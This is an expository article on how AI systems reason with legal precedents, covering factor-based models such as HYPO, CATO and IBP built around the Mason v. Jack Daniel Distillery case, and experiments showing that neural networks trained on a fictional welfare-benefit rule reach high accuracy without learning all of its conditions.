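# Testing Whether Language Models Can Distinguish Legal Precedents When the Facts Change

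## Precedent, distinguishing and the problem of near-duplicate cases

A precedent is a decided case that guides or binds courts in later, similar disputes. Precedents matter most in common law countries such as England and the United States, where judges' past decisions are part of the law. Lawyers who like a precedent's result argue that the new case is the same, while those who dislike it try to distinguish the precedent by finding a factual difference that justifies a different result.

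Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to specify exactly which differences between cases matter, at first to build programs that could construct legal arguments. More recently, they have used this work to test whether language models can work out how a changed fact affects the outcome of a case, or only repeat the outcome of the most similar case available to them.

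### Following a precedent or distinguishing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a common law court must normally follow a binding precedent even if it believes the earlier court got the law wrong. This doctrine is called stare decisis, roughly "standing by things decided". Lower courts cannot overrule higher courts, but most appeal courts can overrule their own earlier decisions in limited circumstances.

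Philosophers have not agreed on why a court should follow a precedent it thinks is mistaken, but judges usually point to fairness and predictability. In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC*, Kagan (2015) wrote for a US Supreme Court majority that refused to overrule a 1964 decision on patent royalties. In passages that Noonan (2015) quotes, the majority reasoned that keeping to precedent makes the law develop evenly and predictably, lets people rely on judicial decisions, and protects the integrity of the courts. When the law is predictable, a bar owner can ask a lawyer whether it protects a house recipe and get a useful answer before anyone has sued.

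All of this applies only when the later case is the "same" as the earlier one. No two cases are identical, so they have to be the same in the respects that matter legally, and whether they are depends partly on how one describes the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manufacturer held liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. That case could be a precedent about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The court's reasoning usually, but not always, favors one level of description.

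Another of the encyclopedia's examples shows how distinguishing works. A trustee, who manages property on someone else's behalf, wrongfully gives some of it away. A court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return it. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The earlier ruling seems to cover this recipient too, but the later court may let the recipient keep the property because the recipient relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it.

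This freedom has limits. The later court must keep all the conditions of the earlier ruling and add at least one more, and the narrower ruling must still produce the original result on the original facts. So the court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it. Formal models, developed mostly since 2004, make this precise by separating forced cases, whose outcome the precedents settle, from open cases, which the court may decide either way.

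### Lynchburg Lemonade as a set of factors

*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama Court of Civil Appeals case about a cocktail, has become a standard example in AI and law. Tony Mason, who had a restaurant and lounge in Huntsville, testified that he invented the drink, a mix of Jack Daniel's whiskey, Triple Sec, sweet and sour mix, and 7-Up, in 1980. He named it Lynchburg Lemonade, and by his estimate it grew to about a third of his alcoholic drink sales. He later sued the distillery for misappropriating a trade secret, meaning valuable business information that its owner keeps from competitors.

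Researchers reduce a case like this to a set of factors, which are stereotyped fact patterns that each favor one side. For trade secret law, most of them use a catalog of 26 factors from CATO, a 1990s teaching program. Factors marked (p) favor the plaintiff, and those marked (d) favor the defendant. The wording is deliberately general. In the short definitions in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), for instance, F15 applies if the plaintiff was the only manufacturer of the product, whether it is a cocktail or a drill part. Fixing the level of description in advance deals with the ginger beer problem.

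Three factors in the usual coding of *Mason* favor the plaintiff. The first is F6(p), security measures, because Mason told the recipe only to his bartenders, instructed each of them to tell no one, and had the drink mixed in the back where customers could not watch. The second is F15(p), unique product, because apparently no other establishment sold the drink. The third is F21(p), the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential, because Winston Randle, a sales representative for the distillery, agreed on cross-examination that he had been under the impression that the recipe was a secret formula. Randle had tried the drink at Mason's lounge in February 1982, learned the recipe, and reported it to his superiors that month. About a year later the company was developing a national promotion for Lynchburg Lemonade.

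The other two factors favor the distillery. Mason testified that he gave Randle part of the recipe because Randle promised that Mason and his band would appear in the advertising. This is F1(d), disclosure in negotiations, and it counts against Mason because people with secrets are supposed to guard them. The distillery also called bartending experts, who testified that the drink belonged to a large family of similar cocktails. At least one witness said he could reproduce the drink after tasting it. This is F16(d), reverse-engineerable information, which means that someone could work out the secret from the finished product.

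*An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2005) lists exactly these five factors and a win for the plaintiff. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists the same, though Bench-Capon warns that the coding is his own and only for illustration. *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) adds a sixth factor, F18(p), identical products, because the distillery marketed the same kind of cocktail. Since F18 also favors Mason, the disagreement hardly weakens the example.

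The opinion is messier than any of these codings. The witnesses disagreed about who told Randle the recipe, and F1 would be doubtful if it was not Mason. The court also noted that Mason had spent little time, effort or money inventing the drink. This weighed against him, but the coding has no entry for it.

Even the label "won by the plaintiff" simplifies what happened. Mason had asked for more than $13 million. The trial judge told the jury that it could award only nominal damages, and the jury found for Mason and gave him one dollar. Both sides appealed. The appeal court held that there was enough evidence for a jury to find that the recipe was a trade secret, without deciding the question itself, and it sent the case back because the judge should have let the jury consider punitive damages. Recording this as a plaintiff's win is reasonable, but a test built from factor codings will contain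 simplifications of this kind.

### Differences that help and differences that hurt

A factual difference helps a lawyer distinguish a precedent only if it makes the current, undecided case weaker than the precedent for the side that won before. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) defines a distinction as a factor that either favors the precedent's winner and is present only in the precedent, or favors the precedent's loser and is present only in the current case.

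Desai and Ashley used *Mason* to teach this to students about to enter law school. The students treated Mason's case as undecided and argued for the distillery against *Boeing v. Sierracin*, a precedent that the plaintiff had won. The two cases share F1, F6 and F21. Seven more factors are present in only one of the cases, but just four of them are distinctions. Boeing had a nondisclosure agreement with the defendant, had restricted what outsiders could do with its information, and could show that the defendant used restricted materials. Mason had none of these advantages. The fourth distinction is that his recipe, unlike Boeing's information, could be reverse engineered.

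The remaining three differences make Mason's case stronger than Boeing's: his product was unique, the distillery's product was identical to his, and, unlike Boeing, he had not disclosed the secret to outsiders. A lawyer for the distillery who raised these differences would be helping Mason. Law professors report that students often make this mistake, finding differences between cases without noticing which side each one favors.

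Very small changes to the facts can therefore help or hurt the plaintiff. Wyner and Bench-Capon's *Argument Schemes for Legal Case-based Reasoning* starts from a simplified version of *Mason*, won by the plaintiff, in which the only factors are a unique product and a disclosure in negotiations. If the defendant also bribed an employee, the precedent supports the plaintiff even more strongly. If the plaintiff also disclosed the secret to outsiders, the defendant can distinguish the precedent. If those outsiders had to keep the information confidential, the plaintiff can answer that distinction. Each of these changes would take about one sentence in a written description of the case.

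### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough

A program with no legal knowledge could predict the outcome of a new case by finding the known case with the most similar wording and choosing the same winner. It would often be right, because disputes described in similar words usually have similar facts, and similar facts usually lead to the same result. If this method picked the right winner in 90 of 100 test cases, it would score the same 90% as a system that carefully compared the facts and made ten mistakes. The score alone would not show which of the two had compared the facts.

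Suppose we add one invented sentence to a description of *Mason*: "In 1981 Mason published the complete recipe in a Huntsville newspaper." The other facts stay the same, including the whispered instructions to the bartenders. The Alabama court relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The relevant passage, which also appears in *Appendix E to §1910.1200* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires "a substantial element of secrecy", such that outsiders would have difficulty getting the information without improper means. Anyone with a copy of the newspaper could get the recipe without difficulty, so Mason should lose. The copying program would still find the original *Mason* to be by far the closest match and answer that the plaintiff wins.

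The edited description is a near-duplicate, a case with almost the same wording and facts as a known case. Machine learning researchers call the correct answer to a test item its label, which here is the winner of the case. The newspaper sentence is a label-changing edit, a change to the facts that should alter the outcome. A sentence saying that it rained on the night of Randle's visit would be a label-preserving edit, a change to the facts or wording that should not affect the outcome.

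Label-preserving edits can be large or legally relevant. An edit could turn the cocktail into a barbecue sauce and rewrite every sentence, and Mason should still win if the legally important facts stay the same. Adding a bribe also preserves the label, since it only strengthens the side that was already winning.

It is harder to be sure that an edit changes the label. Suppose the added sentence says that Mason once told the recipe to a friend in another city. The distillery could then distinguish the precedent, so a court would be free to depart from it but not required to. Reasonable judges could disagree, so a test that marks "plaintiff" as wrong would penalize a defensible answer. The newspaper example avoids this problem because a separate legal requirement, secrecy, decides the case against Mason.

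A test needs both edits that change the correct answer and edits that don't. If it pairs each original case with a near-duplicate that has the opposite label, the copying program gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right, so its score falls to 50%. But a system that reversed its answer whenever it noticed any change would score very well on those edited cases. It would fail on edits that don't change the correct answer, such as the rain sentence.

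Pairs like these create a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is tested on. Training cases with similar wording tend to have the same winner, and the test's author deliberately edits cases to break that pattern. Distribution shifts can also be unplanned, as when a model trained on disputes over manufacturing drawings is applied to disputes over software. An unplanned shift changes many things at once, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. A drop after a one-sentence edit has far fewer possible explanations.

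### Copying from memory and copying from the prompt

The simple program has only one place to copy from, its store of known cases. A language model has two.

A model can copy an answer from what it retained of particular texts in training. The *Mason* opinion is freely available online, and several research papers list the case's factors next to its winner, so a model trained on large amounts of web text has quite likely processed both. Asked about a whiskey company and a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, it could answer "plaintiff" without comparing any facts. Changing the names and the product, or inventing a new case, makes this harder.

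A model can also copy its answer from the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains five precedents with their winners, followed by a current case. The model can pick the precedent that reads most like the current case and repeat its winner, even if all six cases were newly invented for the test. To detect this, a tester has to edit the current case so that the correct winner differs from the winner in the most similar precedent.

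Copying the precedent's result from the prompt is a mistake only when the model overlooks a difference that matters, because a court that finds no distinction is supposed to reach the same result. A model that copies from memory also risks relying on a case that is not in the prompt, perhaps one from another state or one that a higher court has since overruled.

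## HYPO and CATO: cases represented as factors, 1987–1997

The factors used to describe *Mason* descend from HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley built at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. HYPO argued trade secret disputes by comparing them with precedents. Earlier legal programs had used examples, but *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005) calls HYPO the first to use actual decided cases. In the 1990s Ashley and Vincent Aleven simplified HYPO's way of describing cases and used it in CATO, a program for teaching law students at the University of Pittsburgh.

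Other programs of the period looked for the closest known case and copied its outcome. In *Arguing With Cases*, Bench-Capon (1997) considered this a gross simplification of legal reasoning and very prone to error. With HYPO and CATO, the user instead tells the program which side to argue for, and the program chooses precedents by how they can be used in the argument.

### Dimensions

Cases that lawyers regard as alike may have little in common on the surface. In one line of cases, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy* that this is why HYPO compares cases by dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case that can vary by degree.

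One dimension covers secrets that the plaintiff voluntarily disclosed. As described in *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986), it applies if the two companies compete, the defendant had access to the plaintiff's confidential product information, and the plaintiff told some outsiders. HYPO also stores which fact varies (the number of outsiders), what values it can take, and which direction helps the plaintiff (fewer outsiders).

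The finished program had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. Security measures had eight levels, but some of the other dimensions were hardly scales. A nondisclosure agreement with the defendant either existed or didn't, and bribery had only one value, since a bribe helped the plaintiff but its absence didn't help the defendant. Fitting a statistical model to these dimensions would have required hundreds or thousands of cases, far more than a doctoral student could analyze.

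### How HYPO ranks precedents and argues

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) works through HYPO's steps on facts based on *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of misappropriating its secrets. Crown's case was weaker because it had already sold the packs to five stores and disclosed information about them to a third party.

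HYPO first checks which dimensions apply, and in this case only voluntary disclosure does. The program also records near misses, which are dimensions with some but not all of the required facts. One near miss is the dimension for disclosures subject to restriction, which would help Crown if the outsiders had agreed to keep the secret.

Next, HYPO arranges the precedents by the dimensions they share with the current case. It treats one precedent as more "on point" than another only if it shares every dimension the other shares and at least one more. A precedent that shares more dimensions therefore does not always rank higher. In a dispute over blind rivets, one precedent shared three dimensions with the current case and another shared two, but HYPO ranked neither above the other because the two were not both among the three.

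The best precedents for Kawneer were two cases that defendants had won against a company called Midland-Ross. HYPO can then generate a three-ply argument: a point for one side, a response for the other, and a rebuttal. The point for Kawneer is that Midland-Ross lost after disclosing its secrets to outsiders, and that Crown had disclosed its secrets too. The response for Crown is that in one of those cases Midland-Ross had told 100 outsiders, far more than Crown, and that a company called Data General won despite telling 6,000. The rebuttal for Kawneer is that Data General's outsiders had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

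The court that decided the real *Crown* case also relied on the precedent with the 100 outsiders. This is encouraging, although it is only one case.

### Changing the facts

HYPO's last step is to invent hypotheticals. In one, the program adds only the fact that everyone Crown told had agreed to confidentiality. The restriction dimension then applies, so *Data General* shares two dimensions with the current case and becomes more on point than either *Midland-Ross* decision. Kawneer's rebuttal no longer works, and Crown now has the better argument.

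Rissland and Ashley based this step partly on questions from US Supreme Court justices. In *Lynch v. Donnelly*, a case about a city's nativity scene, the justices asked about a scene that was only a barely visible ornament on a Christmas tree. They also asked about an exhibit with no nativity scene, "just three camels out in the desert and a star up in the sky".

The 1986 version of HYPO had five methods for creating hypotheticals. It could supply the missing facts for a near miss, make a case stronger or weaker along a dimension, push it to an extreme, bring in a related dimension, or move the facts toward a real precedent. Rissland and Ashley illustrate these with an invented dispute between two companies, Widget-King and Cupcake. Widget-King has told nobody its secret, so the program changes the facts so that it has told five outsiders, and then raises the number to 150. Cupcake can then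 cite *Midland-Ross*, which involved only 100, although Widget-King can still answer with *Data General*. Widget-King's position improves again if all the outsiders sign nondisclosure agreements, and the program can then raise their number to ten million.

At this point HYPO had gone too far, and it could not detect this because it had no rule that information known to ten million people is no longer secret, whatever they have promised. The newspaper version of *Mason* also depends on the legal requirement of secrecy, and HYPO's dimensions alone would not have settled that case either.

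These hypotheticals appear to be the earliest systematic use of factor changes to probe a legal argument, though they had precursors. *Examples In The Legal Domain* (Rissland, 1982) discussed hypotheticals in contract law, and Rissland and Ashley credit McCarty and Sridharan with a similar manipulation of facts in 1981. *Explaining and Arguing with Examples* (Rissland, Valcarce and Ashley, 1984) described how to modify existing cases to make them stronger or weaker for one party.

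HYPO's hypotheticals came without correct answers, so they were not test questions. The program could show that a new fact gave the plaintiff a better precedent to cite, but it did not decide whether the plaintiff should now win.

### CATO's catalog of factors

CATO replaced dimensions with factors, which, unlike dimensions, are either present or absent. HYPO used the facts of a case to determine which dimensions applied, but in CATO a person reads the case and decides which factors are present. The 26 factors are numbered F1 to F27, with no F9, and 13 favor each side.

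| Favoring the plaintiff (p) | Favoring the defendant (d) |
|---|---|
| F2 Defendant bribed an employee | F1 Disclosure in negotiations |
| F4 Defendant agreed not to disclose | F3 Employee was the sole developer |
| F6 Security measures | F5 Nondisclosure agreement not specific |
| F7 Employee brought tools | F10 Secrets disclosed to outsiders |
| F8 Defendant gained a competitive advantage | F11 Information about customers' business |
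| F12 Disclosures to outsiders restricted | F16 Information reverse-engineerable |
| F13 Noncompetition agreement | F17 Information independently generated |
| F14 Defendant used restricted materials | F19 No security measures |
| F15 Unique product | F20 Information known to competitors |
| F18 Identical products | F23 Waiver of confidentiality |
| F21 Defendant knew information was confidential | F24 Information obtainable elsewhere |
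| F22 Invasive techniques | F25 Information reverse engineered |
| F26 Deception | F27 Disclosure in a public forum |

Factors make cases easier to compare, but they leave out differences of degree. F10 applies whether the plaintiff told one outsider or 6,000, so CATO could not have used the fact that Midland-Ross told many more people than Crown did. Bench-Capon also notes that, with factors, whoever codes the case decides the point at which a dimension stops helping one side and starts helping the other, and lawyers may well want to argue about that point.

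### The factor hierarchy

CATO's other major addition was the factor hierarchy, a graph linking factors to the broader legal concerns they support or undermine. The top level has five issues: whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff kept it secret, whether the parties had a confidential relationship, whether the defendant used the information, and whether the defendant obtained it by improper means. Abstract factors, such as the plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy, sit between the issues and the 26 factors. Security measures are evidence that the plaintiff made such efforts, while disclosure in negotiations is evidence against this.

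The hierarchy helps a lawyer argue about how much a distinction matters. To emphasize a distinction, the lawyer names the broader concern it affects and says that nothing in the other case affects that concern in the same way. To downplay it, the lawyer looks for another factor that makes up for the difference.

Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013), in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, show two ways of downplaying a distinction between cases. They treat *Mason* as undecided and cite *Bryce v. Gladstone*, which a software company won after presenting its product to a potential customer. The defendant in *Bryce* had agreed not to disclose the information, and the distillery in *Mason* had not. Mason's lawyer can substitute his security measures for the agreement, because both count as efforts to maintain secrecy. The lawyer can also argue that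 one factor cancels another. Mason's recipe was easier to reverse engineer than Bryce's product, which favors the distillery, but his drink was unique, which favors Mason, and both factors bear on whether the information was valuable.

The one remaining distinction is that *Bryce* has F18, identical products, and the usual coding of *Mason* doesn't. Prakken and colleagues find no factor that makes up for it, so their argument from *Bryce* fails. They suggest that the products in *Mason* may have been so obviously identical that nobody thought to code the factor. Desai and Ashley's coding of *Mason* includes F18, which removes the distinction. The disagreement over F18 therefore determines whether *Bryce* supports Mason, though it seemed harmless when the only question was whether he won.

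The rules for downplaying can matter just as much. In Wyner and Bench-Capon's version, a factor can serve as a substitute only if the precedent lacks it. Bryce took security measures too, so Mason's lawyer would have no substitute for the missing agreement. CATO's own procedure also blocks interpretations that other factors strongly contradict, according to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997). Anyone who asks a language model to find the significant distinctions, those that a lawyer can emphasize and the opponent cannot downplay, therefore has to specify the rules exactly.

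### A three-ply argument that cites *Mason*

CATO divides legal argument into eight moves. Four of them are drawing an analogy to a favorable case, distinguishing an unfavorable one, emphasizing a distinction, and downplaying a distinction. Two more involve citing a favorable case, either to highlight strengths or to show that weaknesses are not fatal. The last two answer an opponent's precedent with a counterexample, a case that came out the other way and is either equally on point or more so. HYPO already had several of these moves, but emphasizing and downplaying distinctions were new because they require the hierarchy.

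Desai and Ashley's students argued about *Mason* with *Boeing v. Sierracin* as the precedent, but the factor lists can also be used with the cases' roles swapped. Suppose *Boeing* is undecided and Boeing's lawyer cites *Mason*. The two cases still share F1, F6 and F21, but each of the seven unshared factors now has the opposite effect.

| Unshared factor | Present in | *Boeing* as precedent, *Mason* undecided | *Mason* as precedent, *Boeing* undecided |
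|---|---|---|---|
| F4(p) Agreed not to disclose | *Boeing* | Distinction | Helps the plaintiff |
| F12(p) Outsider disclosures restricted | *Boeing* | Distinction | Helps the plaintiff |
| F14(p) Restricted materials used | *Boeing* | Distinction | Helps the plaintiff |
| F16(d) Reverse-engineerable | *Mason* | Distinction | Helps the plaintiff |
| F10(d) Disclosed to outsiders | *Boeing* | Helps the plaintiff | Distinction |
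| F15(p) Unique product | *Mason* | Helps the plaintiff | Distinction |
| F18(p) Identical products | *Mason* | Helps the plaintiff | Distinction |

The reason is that the plaintiff won the precedent in both versions. If Mason could win without a nondisclosure agreement, Boeing's agreement strengthens the analogy and is no reason for Boeing to lose. This is a fortiori reasoning, from a win on weaker facts to a win on stronger ones, and later formal models use it to determine when a precedent binds a court. A student or program that has only memorized "the nondisclosure agreement is a distinction" will get one of the two versions wrong.

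Boeing's lawyer opens by saying that Mason disclosed his recipe in negotiations, but had taken security measures and was dealing with a company that knew the recipe was confidential. Mason won, and the lawyer argues that Boeing should win too because its case shares these three facts.

Sierracin's lawyer responds with the three distinctions: Mason's product was unique, the distillery's product was identical to it, and Mason had not told outsiders. The lawyer can emphasize the first, since a unique product suggests that the information was valuable and none of Boeing's factors does. A counterexample would also help. Suppose a defendant had won a case with F1, F6, F10 and F21. This invented case would be more on point than *Mason* because it shares with *Boeing* every factor that *Mason* does, plus the disclosure to outsiders.

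Boeing's lawyer now has several rebuttals. The plaintiff in the invented case had not restricted what the outsiders could do with the information, but Boeing had. The lawyer can also use this restriction to downplay the distinction based on outsiders, because both factors concern how available the information was. Boeing's products were not coded as identical to Sierracin's, but Sierracin used restricted materials, which also suggests that it used Boeing's information.

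The lack of a unique product (F15) is harder to explain away. The lawyer can cite *Bryce*, whose plaintiff won without F15, to try to show that the weakness is not fatal. *Bryce* also shares F1, F4, F6 and F21 with *Boeing*. Sierracin could point out that *Bryce* involved identical products, but a three-ply argument ends with the rebuttal.

### Testing CATO with law students

Aleven and Ashley (1997), in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, tested CATO for three weeks in a legal writing course for first-year law students at Pittsburgh. Some students used CATO, while a control group learned in small groups from a highly experienced instructor. The CATO students' basic argument skills improved significantly, by about as much as the control group's. But CATO did not prepare students to write a legal memo as well as the instructor did.

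The grader also marked answers generated by CATO without knowing where they came from. CATO was one of the best in the class on the argument test but below average on the memo. Since the program and its students had the same weakness, the eight moves probably cover only part of what a good memo requires.

In the summer of 2000, Desai and Ashley compared two ways of using CATO to teach 45 college seniors to distinguish cases. Twenty-three students read explanations of good and bad distinctions, while the other 22 argued in a simulated courtroom as the fictional lawyer Perry Mason. Each group had eight two-hour sessions, and the teaching differed only in the last two.

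The final test had six questions. The groups did about equally well on the first five. The sixth asked students to distinguish cases in copyright law, which they had not studied with CATO, and the courtroom group did significantly better. That question was a good test of whether students had learned to distinguish cases in general or only to handle trade secret factors. But only 22 students provided usable results, 15 from the courtroom group and 7 from the other. Because the groups lost students so unevenly, the difference could easily reflect which students stayed.

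### What the programs left to people, and IBP

HYPO and CATO could generate arguments for either side, but neither was designed to predict which side would win. CATO's users decided whether to accept or reject its arguments. Both systems also treated every case in the collection as a usable precedent. As Wyner and Bench-Capon point out, they did not account for whether a case came from another jurisdiction or a lower court, or whether a later court had overruled it.

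People also had to read the cases for both systems, entering the facts in a structured form for HYPO and coding 148 cases by hand for CATO.

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley later added prediction in a program called Issue-Based Prediction (IBP). IBP divides a dispute into the issues at the top of CATO's hierarchy and determines which side the factors favor on each. When the factors conflict, it proposes a winner for the issue, searches for precedents with the opposite result, and tries to explain them away. It then combines the results for the issues into a prediction for the case. To win, a plaintiff must show that the information was valuable and kept secret, and that the defendant either obtained it by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship.

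Bench-Capon reports that IBP correctly predicted 91.8% of the outcomes in 184 hand-coded cases and abstained once. A version of HYPO adapted for prediction got about 68%, mainly because it abstained 50 times; it was right about 93% of the time when it gave an answer. A rule-learning program reached 88%, so most of IBP's accuracy may have been achievable without its legal model, once people had identified the factors.

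Brüninghaus and Ashley also built SMILE, a program that tried to identify the factors in written case summaries. When IBP used SMILE's factors instead of factors coded by humans, its accuracy fell to roughly 70%.

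## Neural networks tested on artificial legal cases, 1993–2021

HYPO, CATO and IBP all depended on people who knew trade secret law and could say which facts mattered. Neural networks seemed to avoid this dependence because nobody has to program the law into them. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units with adjustable connections. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers on decided cases with the correct ones and changes the connections to reduce the errors.

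It is hard to check whether a network trained on real cases has learned the right reasons, because nobody has a complete and agreed list of them. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) therefore made up a legal rule, generated cases from it, and examined whether networks trained on those cases had learned the rule.

### A welfare benefit with six conditions

The rule concerns a fictional benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

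1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

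The first and last conditions are the hard ones because, in each, the effect of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only for applicants aged between 60 and 65. Living close to the hospital helps the applicant if the spouse is an in-patient but hurts if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance alone does not help predict the outcome.

Twelve features cover all of these facts. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to test whether they would confuse the networks. In half of the 2,400 training cases, the applicant qualified. He built the other 1,200 in six equal groups, each designed to fail a different condition, and filled in their remaining facts at random.

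He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). On 2,000 new cases they got 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% right, which he thought might be good enough even for a legal application.

To test how the networks handled age, he created applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their ages from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved nearly all of them, including small children. The network with three hidden layers, which had the lowest accuracy, responded to age and sex, but it approved people who were far too young, and its qualifying ages for men and women differed by 15 years instead of five. When he varied the distance to the hospital, all three networks approved nearly everyone.

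### Why four conditions were almost enough

The networks still performed well despite this because an applicant who failed one condition had usually failed several. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022) reported an average of 4.1 failed conditions per rejected applicant in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, a replication first presented in 2021.

Bench-Capon calculated how accurate a network could be if it tested only four of the six conditions and assumed that everyone met the other two. It would correctly approve all 1,200 applicants who qualify and correctly reject the 800 designed to fail one of the four conditions it tests. The remaining 400 are designed to fail one of the other two conditions, but their other facts are random, so many would also fail one of the four. If applicants have an even chance of failing each of the four, the first condition would rule out 200 of the 400,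 the second 100 more, the third 50 and the fourth 25. The network would wrongly approve only the remaining 25 of the 2,400 applicants, for an accuracy of 98.95%.

The assumption of even chances is too cautious. In the replication's data, a random applicant has less than a 20% chance of having paid enough contributions and about a 30% chance of having little enough capital. With these odds, only about six of the 400 would be misclassified, so a network could ignore age and distance and still score about 99.8%.

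To test this explanation, he ran the networks on new data in which every rejected applicant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy dropped to between 72% and 77%.

He then retrained the networks on data of this kind. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two reached about 98% on the single-failure cases. Their outputs now depended on age, with the correct five-year gap between women and men, but the thresholds were at 45 and 50, which is 15 years too early. Their turning point for distance was about 40 miles instead of 50.

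The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after retraining, even though retraining had changed it from approving children to applying a rough version of the pension age.

Bench-Capon had found the missing conditions only because he had written them himself, and he needed the same knowledge to build the better training set. Someone working with real benefit claims would not know which of his two training sets the claims resembled. He suspected the second, because people mostly apply when they have some chance of qualifying and so tend to fail on only one or two points. But he warned against relying on this reasoning, since it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

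### The replication: type A and type B data

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and called the two kinds of data "type A" and "type B". In type A data, rejected applicants fail at least one condition and usually several, while in type B data they fail exactly one. In both types, half of the applicants qualify.

They also built test sets in which a single condition decides the answer. Every applicant in the age-gender test meets the other five conditions, so only age and sex matter. The patient-distance test isolates the sixth condition in the same way. Each set has 40,000 cases.

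The original 2,400 training cases are very few by current standards, so they also trained networks on 50,000 cases. They ran every combination 50 times, and the table gives the average accuracy for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
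| Type B, 2,400 cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| Type A, 50,000 cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| Type B, 50,000 cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The first row reproduces the 1993 result. Half of the applicants in the patient-distance test qualify, so a score of 50.05% is what a program would get by approving everyone. In the age-gender test, 42.5% qualify, so rejecting everyone would have scored 57.5%, better than the network did.

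However, these networks must have learned the four conditions other than age and distance only partly at best. They scored 72.39% on the type B test, whereas a network that had mastered those four and ignored age and distance would score 83.3%.

Adding more type A cases helped surprisingly little. Networks trained on 50,000 of them were almost perfect on the ordinary test but still got more than a third of the patient-distance cases wrong. Networks trained on the 2,400 type B cases did far better on both dedicated tests than those trained on 50,000 type A cases. With 50,000 type B cases, the networks finally placed the age thresholds correctly, at 60 and 65.

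Training on 2,400 type B cases lowered accuracy on the type A test by almost three percentage points, although the applicants in that test should be easier to reject. The results were also less reliable in deeper networks. With three hidden layers and 2,400 type B cases, accuracy on the patient-distance test averaged 74.57% and varied a lot from run to run.

To test whether the networks were too simple to represent the two hard conditions, Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and all the irrelevant features, leaving a benefit that depended only on age, sex, patient type and distance. Networks trained on 50,000 cases scored about 98% or more on both dedicated tests, even with type A data, so they could learn these conditions. Because the simplified version removed the other conditions and the irrelevant features together, it doesn't show which of them had interfered with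 learning.

### Knowing which facts matter without knowing how

Identifying which features a network relies on would be easier than building a dedicated test for every condition. Bench-Capon tried a version of this in 1993 by training a network in reverse, with the outcome as its input. Most of the relevant features stood out, but distance and patient type did not, and two irrelevant features ranked above sex.

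Better tools now exist for explaining a network's answers. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, applied two popular ones, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer. SHAP exposed the problem in networks trained on 2,400 type A cases. Sex and patient type were missing from the top 20 features, and distance looked no more important than the irrelevant features.

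For networks trained on 50,000 type A cases, SHAP gave patient type and distance high importance, as it should for a network that had learned the rule. But these networks scored 64.44% on the patient-distance test. They used the relevant facts incorrectly, and a lawyer who read only the list of important features would not have seen the error.

### Dutch tort law

Because the welfare benefit was fictional, Steging and colleagues also used real law, the part of the Dutch civil code on when someone must repair damage they caused. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) quotes the two articles involved. The act must be unlawful, for instance because it violated a right or a statutory duty without justification. It must also be imputable to the person, meaning it resulted from their fault or from something for which they are answerable by law or common opinion.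 There is no duty to repair if the rule they broke was not meant to prevent that kind of damage.

In this model, ten yes-or-no features describe each case, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Of these, 112 lead to a duty to repair. Half of the cases in the rebalanced training sets had this outcome.

Networks trained on 5,000 cases, many of them repeats, were perfect or nearly perfect on every test. This is not very informative, because a table listing all 1,024 answers would do just as well. The more interesting networks were trained on only 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities, and scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test.

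There were again two dedicated test sets. The unlawfulness test has 168 cases in which only the lawfulness of the act is decisive, and the networks got 93% to 96% of them right. The imputability test has 128 cases, and they got 91% to 94% right. (The paper's formulas attach these two names to the wrong conditions, but the sizes of the test sets match the statute.)

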